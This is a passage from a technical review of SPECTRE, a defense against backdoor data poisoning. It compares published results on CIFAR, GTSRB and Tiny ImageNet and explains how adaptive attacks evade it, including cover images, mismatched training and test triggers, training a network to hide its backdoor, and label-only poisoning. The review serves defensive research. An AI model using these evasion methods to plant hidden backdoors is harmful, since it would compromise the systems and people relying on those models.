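| Tiny ImageNet | ISSBA | 1% | 67% | 67.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 1% | 67% | 67.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | FTrojan | 5% | 91% | 90.7% |

Only three of these 14 results are clearly better than random deletion: BAAT on CIFAR-100 and BPP on both datasets. Yang and colleagues count a true positive rate above 80% as a success, but the results for BadNets, FTrojan and ISSBA on CIFAR-100 are above 80% only because most of the class was poison.

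SPECTRE did worse than chance in several tests. Against the BadNets and Blended attacks on Tiny ImageNet, it deleted 1,000 images, including about 492 of the target class's 500 clean ones. It had ranked the clean images as the outliers, as expected when most of a class is poisoned.

A defender might notice some of these attacks just by counting the images in each class. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-100 with changed labels leaves the target class with about 3,000 images instead of 500. But clean-label attacks do not change class sizes, and SPECTRE also did worse than random on the two that poisoned half a class, COMBAT on CIFAR-10 and BAAT on Tiny ImageNet.

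Qi and colleagues' results on GTSRB, a set of 39,211 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, fit the same pattern. BadNets, Blended and Trojan each poisoned 1% of the dataset, or about 30% of a class of average size, and SPECTRE found at least 98% of the poison. It also found 98% of the poison from Dynamic, which poisoned 0.3% of the dataset. After retraining, Blended still succeeded 15% of the time on average, while the other three attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time.

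SPECTRE failed against the two attacks that poisoned the most images. SIG poisoned 2% of the dataset, about 784 images from a single class. SPECTRE found 39% of them, and the attack success rate fell only from 53% to 35%. WaNet poisoned 5%, about 1,960 images, and SPECTRE found none of them in any of the three runs.

SPECTRE probably found none of the poison because it never searched the target class, unless that class was one of the largest in the dataset. An average class would be about 68% poison after the WaNet attack, and SPECTRE would have deleted half of every class it searched, so searching such a class would have removed some poison however the examples were ranked. Spectral signatures found 54% of the same poison, and the attack success rate fell from 70% to 7%, but it deleted about half of the whole dataset.

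### Backdoors that survived on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, used the code released with SPECTRE and got far worse results. They trained a small nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The trigger was either a fixed mark in the corner of the image or three marks in different places. The table gives attack success rates for the six attacks for which they report SPECTRE results. Two of the clean-label attacks altered the images to make them harder to recognize, and two only added the trigger.

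| Attack | Poison, share of dataset | No defense | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 50.5% | 55.7% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Clean-label, altered | 1.5% | 15.7% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, altered | 5% | 58.6% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 26.1% | 18.5% | 9.2% | 3.6% |
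| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 50.6% | 44.1% | 24.7% | 3.4% |

The last three rows are weak evidence against SPECTRE. If the poison rates refer to the whole dataset, as the paper's definitions imply, these attacks poisoned at least half of the target class. The first two rows are stronger evidence. In those attacks, 750 mislabeled images made up about 13% of the class, and Hayase and colleagues, as well as later teams, found that SPECTRE could handle attacks of about that size. Yet it had almost no effect on the first attack and didn't help against the second.

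Khaddaj and colleagues measured how well the attacks worked after retraining, not how much poison SPECTRE had found, so it is hard to tell why the backdoor survived. SPECTRE may have searched the wrong class, or the released code may have used a layer of the smaller network where the poisoned examples did not stand out. Either problem would leave the backdoor intact and have little effect on clean accuracy, which changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

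Spectral signatures did better than SPECTRE in all six tests, the opposite of the original finding. The team had written its own version of spectral signatures, and one member, Mądry, had helped invent the method. The team may have known spectral signatures better than SPECTRE, which could have affected the comparison, but this is unlikely to explain why one attack still succeeded 88% of the time against SPECTRE.

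Han and colleagues also found working backdoors after applying SPECTRE, using an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and four newer clean-label attacks. Each attack poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the target class. Narcissus uses a separate network to optimize its trigger as a strong signal of the target class. The three Wicked attacks use ordinary triggers but choose which images to poison, because some images contribute more to a backdoor than others. The table gives average attack success rates over ten runs.

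| Attack | No defense | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

SPECTRE largely stopped Narcissus, though clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.5%. It had no effect on Wicked-BadNets. The result for Wicked-SIG is surprising, since SPECTRE found 99.8% of the poison when Yang and colleagues applied the SIG trigger to the same share of the class.

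The choice of images may be one reason. If the chosen images plant a backdoor more efficiently, fewer of them need to get past the filter. They might also differ less from the rest of the class. Or the two teams may have configured SPECTRE differently. True positive rates could show which explanation is right, but Han and colleagues don't report them for these attacks. None of the defenses in the table did well against all three Wicked attacks. SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, did best, but Wicked-Blended still succeeded against it 46% of the time.

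### Why the results differ

The team that used SPECTRE's released code got some of the worst results, so faulty reimplementations cannot explain all the poor ones. Implementation details still matter, since changing the deletion rule alone raised the false positive rate more than tenfold in the 2022 tests.

Bad estimates of the poison rate are not the main cause of SPECTRE's failures either. Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both gave SPECTRE the correct rate, and it still failed on GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

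SPECTRE has worked well on some small classes, which seemed likely to cause trouble because they give its robust estimator less data. In the best test of this, the BAAT attack on CIFAR-100 poisoned 50 of the 500 images in a class, and SPECTRE found all 50. One attack is not much evidence, but SPECTRE also found at least 98% of the poison in four attacks on GTSRB. A high share of poison in the class explains more of the failures than a shortage of images does. The two are related, since an attacker needs fewer images to poison a large share of a small class.

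The difficulty of finding the target class among many may explain the WaNet result on GTSRB, but not the failures on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where SPECTRE was given the target class.

SPECTRE can detect poison whose trigger changes the whole image. On CIFAR-10, it found 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples from the Blended, SIG and BPP attacks. It also found all of those from Dynamic, an attack whose trigger differs from image to image.

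The type of trigger seems to matter more as the share of poison rises. When poisoned images made up a third of the target class in Yang and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE found 95% of them for FTrojan, 80% for ISSBA and 54% for WaNet. WaNet also adds distorted images that keep their correct labels, equal to 10% of the dataset in this test. Some of these are in the target class, which may make clean and poisoned images harder to tell apart.

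### Comparison with newer defenses

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison. Their method, SCR, tries to reconstruct each training image's representation as a weighted average of the representations of verified clean images from the same class. The residual is the part the average cannot reproduce. If many residuals in a class point in the same direction, SCR marks the class as suspicious and flags the images that lie furthest along that direction.

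Qi and colleagues' method, confusion training, instead trains the network on the suspect data together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels keep the network from learning what the real classes look like, but they do not interfere with the trigger. Suspect images that the network still classifies as labeled are therefore likely to be poisoned.

The table also includes SAM-Beatrix and FLARE. SAM-Beatrix first trains the model in a way that amplifies the backdoor's effect, then looks for unusual statistics in the activations. FLARE combines activations from several layers. The table gives the average share of poisoned examples that each method found across attacks, including those designed to hide in the representations.

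| Defense | What the defender supplied | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 30 clean images per class | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SPECTRE | Target class and number of poisoned images | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 30 clean images per class | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Confusion training | 30 clean images per class | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% |
| FLARE | Neither | 41.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

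On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE had the highest average of the eight existing defenses that Yang and colleagues tested. That is a good result for a method from 2021, but SPECTRE had help that a real defender wouldn't have. On the other two datasets, much of its average came from classes that were mostly poison, where random deletion would have done about as well.

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in every test and flagged nothing in the three unpoisoned datasets. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1% on each dataset. Unlike SPECTRE, SCR can return a result of no poisoned classes.

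Some other methods do not look for outliers in the representations. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) presents one that Khaddaj and colleagues tested alongside SPECTRE. The method assumes that training on poisoned images does not improve a model's accuracy on clean ones, and uses this to separate the two groups. It brought the attack success rate below 1% in six of their eight attacks. The other two, clean-label attacks that only added a trigger, still succeeded 10% and 26% of the time.

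Khaddaj and colleagues' own method assumes that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature shared by the same number of images does. For each attack, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of the dataset to measure these effects, which took about a day on 16 GPUs. SPECTRE trains only one network before it deletes any examples. Confusion training falls in between, taking roughly twice as much computing time as spectral signatures.

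Teams that propose a new defense have a reason to tune it more carefully than its rivals, so some of SPECTRE's poor results may reflect less careful tuning. Its good results are more convincing because Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, who reported them, had nothing to gain from them. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which introduces the library of the same name, warns that differences in test settings and trouble reproducing earlier work have led to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions throughout the field.

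Like SPECTRE, other defenses have done worse in other teams' tests than in their designers' own. Qi and colleagues, who designed confusion training, reported that it found at least 96% of the poison from every attack they tested on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that it missed all the poison from BPP on the same dataset. They gave it 300 clean images instead of the usual 2,000, but in Qi and colleagues' tests it had found at least 84% of the poison from each attack with only 250. FLARE did poorly in two independent tests, and in one of them, by Han and colleagues, it cut the model's accuracy to about 50%. SCR's results are better than those of any of these methods, but so far they come only from the team that designed it.

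## Can an attacker who anticipates the defense defeat it?

An attacker who anticipates SPECTRE can defeat it, at least with a moderate amount of poison. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi and colleagues designed two attacks that require access only to the training data. SPECTRE removed almost none of the poison from either attack on CIFAR-10. However, hiding the poison makes one of the attacks succeed less often, and both become easier to detect as the attacker adds more poison. The attacks may also have worked partly by making SPECTRE search the wrong class, which a defender could address.

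### How an attacker can hide poison in the representations

In an ordinary attack with wrong labels, the poisoned images stand out because the trigger alone predicts the target label. Qi and colleagues weaken this connection by adding the trigger to images from all classes but relabeling only some of them. The rest, which might be called cover images, keep their correct labels.

Suppose 300 images carry the trigger and the attacker relabels half of them as "deer". A network that classified every image with the trigger as "deer" would get the other half wrong. It also cannot learn a simple rule for telling the halves apart, because the attacker chose them at random. To fit the training data, the network has to combine the trigger with other features of each image, so its response to the trigger no longer dominates the representation.

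The random choice seems to matter. An earlier attack called TaCT also uses correctly labeled images with the trigger, but it labels images with the trigger "deer" only if they come from one class. A network can learn that rule easily, and SPECTRE found all the poison from TaCT on CIFAR-10.

Cover images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts fainter or partial versions of the trigger in the training images and uses the full trigger only when attacking the finished model. The full trigger produces a stronger signal than any of the cover images did. The partial versions also differ from one training image to the next, which keeps the poisoned representations from forming one tight group.

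### Why whitening cannot recover a small shift

As derived earlier, poison adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance of a whitened class, where D is the shift measured in clean standard deviations. Whitening cannot make D larger. The table shows what happens as D shrinks when 150 of the 5,150 images in a class are poisoned, assuming perfect whitening and normally distributed data. The last column also assumes that the defender knows the exact direction of the shift and deletes the 225 images that score highest along it.

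| Shift D | Variance along the shift | Poisoned images removed, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.02 | practically all |
| 3 | 1.25 | about 114 |
| 1 | 1.03 | about 22 |

With 50 dimensions and about 5,000 examples, chance alone gives some clean directions a measured variance of about 1.2. A shift of 3 therefore barely stands out, and a shift of 1 is lost in the noise. A better covariance estimate would not help, since these figures already assume a perfect one.

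In the middle row, a defender who looked along the right direction in the right class could still remove most of the poison. But SPECTRE chooses which class to search by its average QUE score, which depends on how far the variances exceed 1. A top variance of 1.25 hardly distinguishes the poisoned class from a clean class with slightly heavy tails. An attacker could therefore make SPECTRE search the wrong class before the outlier score itself fails.

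Qi and colleagues made the shift much smaller than in ordinary attacks, but did not eliminate it. They still saw a difference when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the flat boundary that best separated poisoned images from clean ones.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main tests used a 20-layer ResNet. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class. Adap-Blend, which overlays a faint picture on the image, also added 150 cover images, and Adap-Patch, which uses several small patches, added 300. SPECTRE received the true number of poisoned images, chose which class to clean, and deleted 1.5 times that many images from it. A higher silhouette score means that the clean and poisoned representations separate more clearly.

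| Attack | Attack success, no defense | Poison found by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| Blended | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 99.8% | 7.7% | 0.44 |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 100% | 1.6% | 0.40 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
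| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

In these tests, SPECTRE was the best of the four defenses against the ordinary attacks, but it failed against both adaptive ones. Random flips and shifts during training can affect how well a defense works, so Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without them and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

Every figure is an average of three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. Its other tests allow a rough estimate of that variation. In six versions of Adap-Blend with more cover images, SPECTRE removed no poison, yet the attack's average success rate after retraining differed from the original by up to 8 percentage points in either direction. Adap-Blend's drop from 76.5% to 69.0% could therefore be chance, but variation of that size cannot explain the gap between the adaptive attacks and the ordinary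 ones.

The type of trigger doesn't explain it either. Qi and colleagues ran an attack with the same patches as Adap-Patch but no cover images, and SPECTRE found 94.7% of the poisoned images. When they added cover images to an existing attack that uses several separate pixels as its trigger, SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 64% to 10%, and the attack's success rate after retraining rose from 2.4% to 62.5%.

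The results were similar on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. SPECTRE found all the poison from ordinary blended and patch attacks, and none from the adaptive versions. It also found none from either adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 when the network was a VGG-16 or a MobileNet-V2.

### What the attacker gives up

Cover images make the poison harder to find but weaken the attack. The table shows this for Adap-Blend with 150 poisoned images throughout.

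| Cover images | Attack success, no defense | Poison found by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Weakening and varying the trigger was not enough to defeat SPECTRE without cover images. SPECTRE missed a third of the poisoned images, but the 49 or so left in the training set were too few to keep the backdoor working. Cover images were not enough alone either. When the attacker used them with the same full trigger in training and at test time, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time without a defense and 33% after SPECTRE.

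The attacker also has to keep the amount of poison within a certain range. With 50 poisoned images, Adap-Blend succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary blended attack. SPECTRE caught 84% of the poison from that ordinary attack, so using less poison was not enough to avoid detection. Qi and colleagues found that the defenses detected much more of the poison when the attacker used 1,000 poisoned images, about a sixth of the class. They suggest that with so many examples, the network learns a strong response to the trigger despite the cover images.

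Adap-Patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 barely dropped, but its test-time trigger is conspicuous. STRIP, the 2019 method that blends images, flagged 99% of the triggered test images and 10% of the clean ones. When the trigger was less conspicuous, STRIP flagged only 5% of the triggered images, but the attack succeeded just 26% of the time. Adap-Blend didn't have this problem, since STRIP flagged only 7% of its triggered images, a lower rate than the 10% for clean images.

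### Did SPECTRE search the wrong class?

SPECTRE did worse than chance against Adap-Patch. Deleting 225 images at random from the target class in each of three runs would have removed about 20 poisoned images in total, but SPECTRE removed none. Either the poisoned images looked more typical of the class than the clean ones did, or SPECTRE was deleting images from another class. The paper doesn't report which class SPECTRE chose.

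The VGG-16 results favor the second explanation. Spectral signatures found 59% of the poison from Adap-Blend and 53% from Adap-Patch, while SPECTRE found none. Spectral signatures deletes images from every class, so it cannot miss the target class. Since it found this much poison with a simpler score, SPECTRE would probably have found at least some if it had looked in the right class.

Tests on German traffic signs are also weak evidence that the adaptive attacks can hide their poison from SPECTRE. It found none of their poison, but it also found none from Dynamic, TaCT or the ordinary blended attack. In the same team's confusion-training paper, SPECTRE searched half of the classes instead of one and found 98% of the poison from Dynamic at the same poison rate. The choice of class is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

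Yang and colleagues, who gave SPECTRE the target class, provide indirect evidence. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found an average of 85.6% of the poison from the ten attacks listed in the previous section. The average rose to 86.0% when it included attacks designed to hide in the representations, so SPECTRE must have found an average of at least about 86% of the poison from those attacks. Yang and colleagues generally used more poison, which could also have made those attacks easier to detect.

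If the choice of class is the weak point, a defender can avoid the problem by deleting images from every class. With 150 poisoned images, that means deleting 2,250 images, or 4.5% of CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues did not test this with SPECTRE, and it would not help against an attacker who made the shift small enough to defeat the score itself. On the 20-layer ResNet, spectral signatures searched every class but found only 13% of the poison from Adap-Blend and 10% from Adap-Patch.

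### Attackers who control the training

An attacker who trains the model has much more power than one who only contributes data. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, showed how such an attacker can hide a backdoor. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from a representation whether the input carried the trigger. The main network learned to classify images correctly and to make the discriminator fail at the same time. Its training objective was

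classification loss − λ × discriminator loss

where λ sets how much weight concealment gets. The main network lowers this total by classifying well and by raising the discriminator's loss. If training succeeds fully, clean and triggered inputs have the same distribution of representations, with no difference in average or in spread.

Tan and Shokri put a white square on 5% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained a VGG network. With ordinary training, spectral signatures cut the attack success rate to 1.5% and activation clustering to 1.9%. When the network was trained to conceal the backdoor, the attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time against spectral signatures and 96.2% against activation clustering. Their work predates SPECTRE, but SPECTRE would presumably fail on such a network too, because no outlier score can separate two groups with identical distributions.

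This does not break SPECTRE in the setting it was built for, where the defender trains the network and an attacker who only supplies data cannot add a term to the training objective. The result matters to a company that hires a contractor to train its model and then uses the contractor's network to check the data. The company would do better to train its own network on the same data. In Tan and Shokri's experiment, that would have turned the concealed attack back into the ordinary one that both older defenses stopped.

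Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who only contributes data could make poisoned and clean representations indistinguishable. Their attacks reduced the difference but did not remove it.

Some attackers fall between these two positions. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, the attacker compresses a large dataset into a small synthetic one for others to train on, and can therefore shape every training example. Even when given the target class, SPECTRE detected this attack with at most 50% accuracy in every test on the STL10 dataset, though it did well in some tests on photographs of house numbers.

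### Attacks that need very few images

An attacker could reduce the number of poisoned images instead of the shift, since the excess variance depends on both. Hayase and Oh, two of SPECTRE's authors, developed such an attack in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022). They optimized each poisoned image for its effect on the trained network. They made this practical with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that predicts how a network will respond to training data without retraining it each time.

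The experiment used a faint striped trigger and a network trained to distinguish only trucks from deer. Thirty optimized poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 90.7%, compared with 49.6% for thirty ordinary ones. The ordinary attack needed about 300 images to do about as well as thirty optimized ones. Ten optimized images gave a success rate of 72.1%.

The optimization tended to make the trigger on the training images fainter, and Hayase and Oh's analysis explains why. Write p for the effect of the training trigger on the features the model uses, and a for the effect of the test trigger, in both cases counting only the part that clean data do not already account for. In a linear approximation, one poisoned image changes the prediction for a triggered test image by an amount proportional to

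(p · a) / |p|²

If p points in the same direction as a but is half as long, the change is twice as large. The model must fit the target label from a weak signal, so it gives that signal more weight, and the full trigger has a larger effect at test time. Qi and colleagues rely on a similar mismatch between training and test triggers.

Both features could weaken SPECTRE. Thirty poisoned images are about 0.7% of the roughly 4,000 deer images in this experiment. Even if they were shifted by 6 standard deviations of the clean data, they would raise the variance only from 1 to about 1.27, which is close to what chance can produce in 50 dimensions. However, the network may amplify a faint trigger into a large shift in the representation. Hayase and Oh cite SPECTRE in the 2022 version of their paper but report no test against it, so how well SPECTRE would do against their attack is unknown.

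The attack is also hard to scale. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of training examples, and all the experiments used only two classes. But the attacker doesn't need all the training data. In one test, the success rate fell from 96% to 73% when the attacker knew only a quarter of the data.

### Attacks that change only labels

The same two researchers, with Rishi Jha, did test SPECTRE on FLIP, the label-only attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. FLIP starts with networks that learned a backdoor from ordinary poisoned images. It then searches for labels that would make training on clean images change a network's parameters in a similar way. The training data contain no trigger, so the defender has no altered images to find.

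SPECTRE still stopped this attack. With 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels changed, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with either a striped trigger or patches in the corners. The success rate stayed at 79% or higher after either of the older defenses. After SPECTRE, it averaged 1.7% over ten runs for the stripes and 3.4% for the patches. The patch average has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which suggests that the runs varied widely. For example, nine runs near 1% and one near 27% would produce those figures.

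FLIP chooses labels for their effect on the network and does not try to hide them from a defense. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on images of trucks, which may leave SPECTRE a fairly coherent group to find. The FLIP paper describes finding strong attacks that bypass SPECTRE as a rewarding direction for research.

Later results suggest that the choice of classes made the problem easier. In the dog-to-cat test by Dey and Islam, the attack still succeeded 51% of the time after SPECTRE, whereas a network trained on correct labels classified only 6% of the dog images with the trigger as cats. Dogs and cats look alike, so an attacker has more images to choose from. Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel without the new label differing from those of most similar images. They found 265 dogs that could be relabeled as cats, the most for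 any pair of classes in CIFAR-10, but no trucks that could be relabeled as deer.

### How defenders have responded

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that every defense has to assume something about the data or the attack, so an informed attacker can try to violate that assumption. Changing the assumption may still make the attacker's job harder. Qi and colleagues tested their attacks on several defenses that don't look for separate groups in the representations. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it, cut Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2% but left Adap-Blend's at 72.4%. Neural attention distillation, which retrains the network using clean data, cut the two success rates to 19.5% and 9.5%, respectively, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 81%.

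SCR, which relies on verified clean images, still uses representations, but in the previous section it performed well even against some attacks designed to hide in them.

Dey and Islam took their representations from DINOv2, a public image model that the attacker cannot influence and that never sees the suspect labels. They flagged images that resembled another class more than the one on their label. Against FLIP on trucks and deer, deleting 6% of the dataset cut the attack's success rate to 0.2%. On dogs and cats, the success rate fell to 24%, about half of what remained after SPECTRE. The same check should work on Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, since most of their poisoned images still show one class and carry the label of another, but Dey and Islam tested only FLIP.

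Switching SPECTRE to DINOv2's representations probably would not work. DINOv2 has not learned the trigger, so its representations of the poisoned images should not form a separate group. When Dey and Islam applied activation clustering to DINOv2's representations in the dog test, it ranked poisoned images below clean ones more often than above them.

Dey and Islam also tested the new check against an attacker who knew the scoring method and chose which labels to change so as to evade it. The method that had done best against ordinary FLIP found only 1.4% of the changed labels. A cruder method, which counts how many similar images have a different label, found 58.5% of them. The cruder method was also harder to evade, since an attacker who targeted it could find only 5 label changes that stayed below its threshold, compared with 579 for the other method. But when Dey and Islam switched to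 the method the attacker had not targeted and retrained the networks, the attack succeeded about as often as it did without the switch.

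## Does it work beyond ordinary image classification?

In federated learning, SPECTRE alone cannot keep a backdoor out, but it works well as part of a larger defense. It found almost no poisoned examples when the network was trained without labels, and it rarely stopped attacks on fine-tuned networks. A limited search found no direct test of SPECTRE on text, program code, audio or language-model fine-tuning, so the evidence in those areas comes from related methods.

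### Federated learning

In each round of federated learning, some of the participating devices, called clients, train the shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. An attacker who controls some clients can train the model on mislabeled images that contain a trigger. The server never receives those images, so it cannot score them.

Wang and colleagues, who include two of SPECTRE's authors, score clients instead. Each client averages the representations of its target-label examples and sends the average to the server. The server runs SPECTRE on these averages, treating each as the representation of a single image, and drops the highest-scoring clients, about 1.5 times as many as it assumes are malicious.

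This filter is not enough for a model that trains continuously, because it misses a few malicious clients and their influence builds up over many rounds. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. They trained a model for 12,000 rounds on the ten digits from EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 3% of clients malicious. The attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defense they tested, though it rose most slowly under SPECTRE.

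Stopping the training early can help, but only when few clients are malicious. With 3% malicious clients, the network classified 99% of ordinary digits correctly before the attack success rate passed 1%. With 25%, it learned the backdoor first. An early-stopped model also can't adapt when the data change. The team's solution, shadow learning, therefore uses two models:

- The backbone model learns continuously from all clients, including malicious ones. It contains the backdoor, but it keeps up with changes in the data and provides the representations for the filter.
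- The shadow model starts from random weights, learns only from clients that pass the filter and stops early. The server trains a new one when the backbone's accuracy on the target label changes by more than 2%.

The backbone classifies each new image. If it predicts the target label, the shadow model determines the final prediction. A successful attack always produces the target label, so it has to fool the shadow model too.

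The table gives attack success rates when clients had similar data that did not change over time.

| Dataset | SPECTRE alone, 15% malicious | Shadow learning, 15% malicious | SPECTRE alone, 45% malicious | Shadow learning, 45% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 99.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 1.4% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 7.7% | 84.7% | 22.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.2% | 7.2% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

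SPECTRE's filter contributed to these results. On EMNIST with 45% malicious clients, early stopping worked poorly without a filter but did well with SPECTRE's, even without the backbone. The theory doesn't explain this success, since the server used only 50 clients per round, and the theorem described earlier would require on the order of 300,000 for 32 dimensions and 15% malicious clients.

The team also tested changes to the data during training, with 15% of clients malicious. When every client lost 90% of its images of the digits 2 to 5, the attack succeeded 1.0% of the time, and accuracy stayed at 99.7%. The defense did much worse when honest clients lost images of the target digit and malicious clients kept theirs. Attack success was 14.7% when each honest client had five such images and 74.6% when it had one. Each malicious client still had ten poisoned images, so a malicious client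 that passed the filter had far more influence on the target label than an honest one. Stopping earlier reduced the two rates to 4.2% and 33.8%, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues consider this kind of change rare in practice.

When clients' data differ, attack success also depends on what the clients send. With EMNIST divided among clients by its original users, attack success was 3% to 11%, depending on the share of malicious clients. It rose to 57% to 74% when each client sent one average over all its images, probably because that average mostly reflects which digits the client has. When clients instead sent a separate representation for each image with the target label, attack success fell to 1% to 5%, but the server received more private information.

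### Supervised learning with trusted images

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares SPECTRE with other detectors under three kinds of training. In this comparison, SPECTRE received 1,000 clean images, which the original method does not use. The paper's own detector, also called ASSET, trains a network to respond weakly to known clean images and strongly to images in the suspect set. The two effects roughly cancel for clean images in the suspect set, so mainly the poisoned images produce a strong response.

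In ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE's results depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Poison, share of dataset | Poison found by SPECTRE | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 96.9% | 96.5% → 34.8% |
| Blended | 5% | 99.8% | 94.9% → 6.6% |
| WaNet | 10% | 1.0% | 99.4% → 100% |
| ISSBA | 1% | 80.2% | 92.6% → 14.0% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.8% | 100% → 100% |
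| Sleeper Agent | 1% | 99.4% | 76.7% → 0.9% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 0% | 99.7% → 99.8% |

The label-consistent result is probably a misprint, since SPECTRE would have left only one poisoned image in the training set. Spectral signatures found 80% of the same poisoned images and cut the attack's success rate to 10.6%.

The Narcissus result is more worrying. The attack used only 25 images, about 0.5% of the target class, and SPECTRE found none of them. It also missed 23 of 25 BadNets images and all 25 Blended ones. Han and colleagues found that SPECTRE largely stopped Narcissus when the attack used 500 images.

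The WaNet failure may reflect how the team ran SPECTRE. The reported rates imply that it deleted about 7,500 images, only 50 of them poisoned. Many of the deleted images must have come from outside the target class, which had at most 5,000 clean images, but the original method deletes from only one class.

Searching several classes did help when Pan and colleagues planted four backdoors with different target classes. SPECTRE found 84% to 99% of the poisoned images from three of the backdoors but almost none from the fourth, WaNet. It also deleted 26.5% of the clean images.

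In Pan and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE found at least 98% of the poison even when 20% of the dataset carried a BadNets or Blended trigger, so that poison made up about two-thirds of the target class. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it often did no better than chance at such levels. The 1,000 clean images may explain the difference, because a covariance estimated from them would describe clean data no matter how much poison the class contained, but Pan and colleagues don't explain how SPECTRE used those images.

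### Learning without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabeled data. SimCLR, one such method, makes two altered versions of each image and trains the network to give them similar representations while keeping the representations of different images apart. A developer can then train a final layer on a small labeled set. Here, the attacker poisons the unlabeled images.

SPECTRE has no classes to search here. Pan and colleagues gave it representations from a SimCLR network and presumably scored the whole dataset at once, as they did with two other class-by-class methods. It failed against all three attacks:

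- CTRL hides a faint pattern in the image's color frequencies. It poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and SPECTRE found two. The attack succeeded 81.4% of the time both before and after.
- A checkerboard trigger and a colored-square trigger each poisoned 2,500 images. SPECTRE found 16 and 59. Both attacks worked less than 20% of the time without a defense, so these results matter less.

In all three tests, deleting the same number of images at random would have found more poison.

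A likely cause is that the data is no longer separated by class. CTRL's poison made up 10% of the target class but only 1% of the dataset. Differences between classes can also hide the poison, and a mixture of ten classes is far from the single normal distribution that the robust estimator assumes.

Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations among a network's activations, found 73% of CTRL's poisoned examples and cut the attack's success rate to 16.8%, so the trigger did affect the activations. ASSET found 97% of the poisoned examples and cut the success rate to 2.5%.

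### Fine-tuning an existing network

In transfer learning, a developer takes a network already trained on other data and fine-tunes it on a smaller labeled dataset. Class labels are available again, but the network's representations need to change less. If the developer trains only the last layer, the representations cannot change at all, so training cannot amplify the trigger, which SPECTRE relies on. The existing features must still respond to the trigger somewhat, or the last layer could not learn the backdoor.

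Pan and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained on ImageNet. The poison shares in the table refer to the whole fine-tuning dataset.

| Attack | Poison | Layers trained | Found, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Found, STL-10 | Attack success, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
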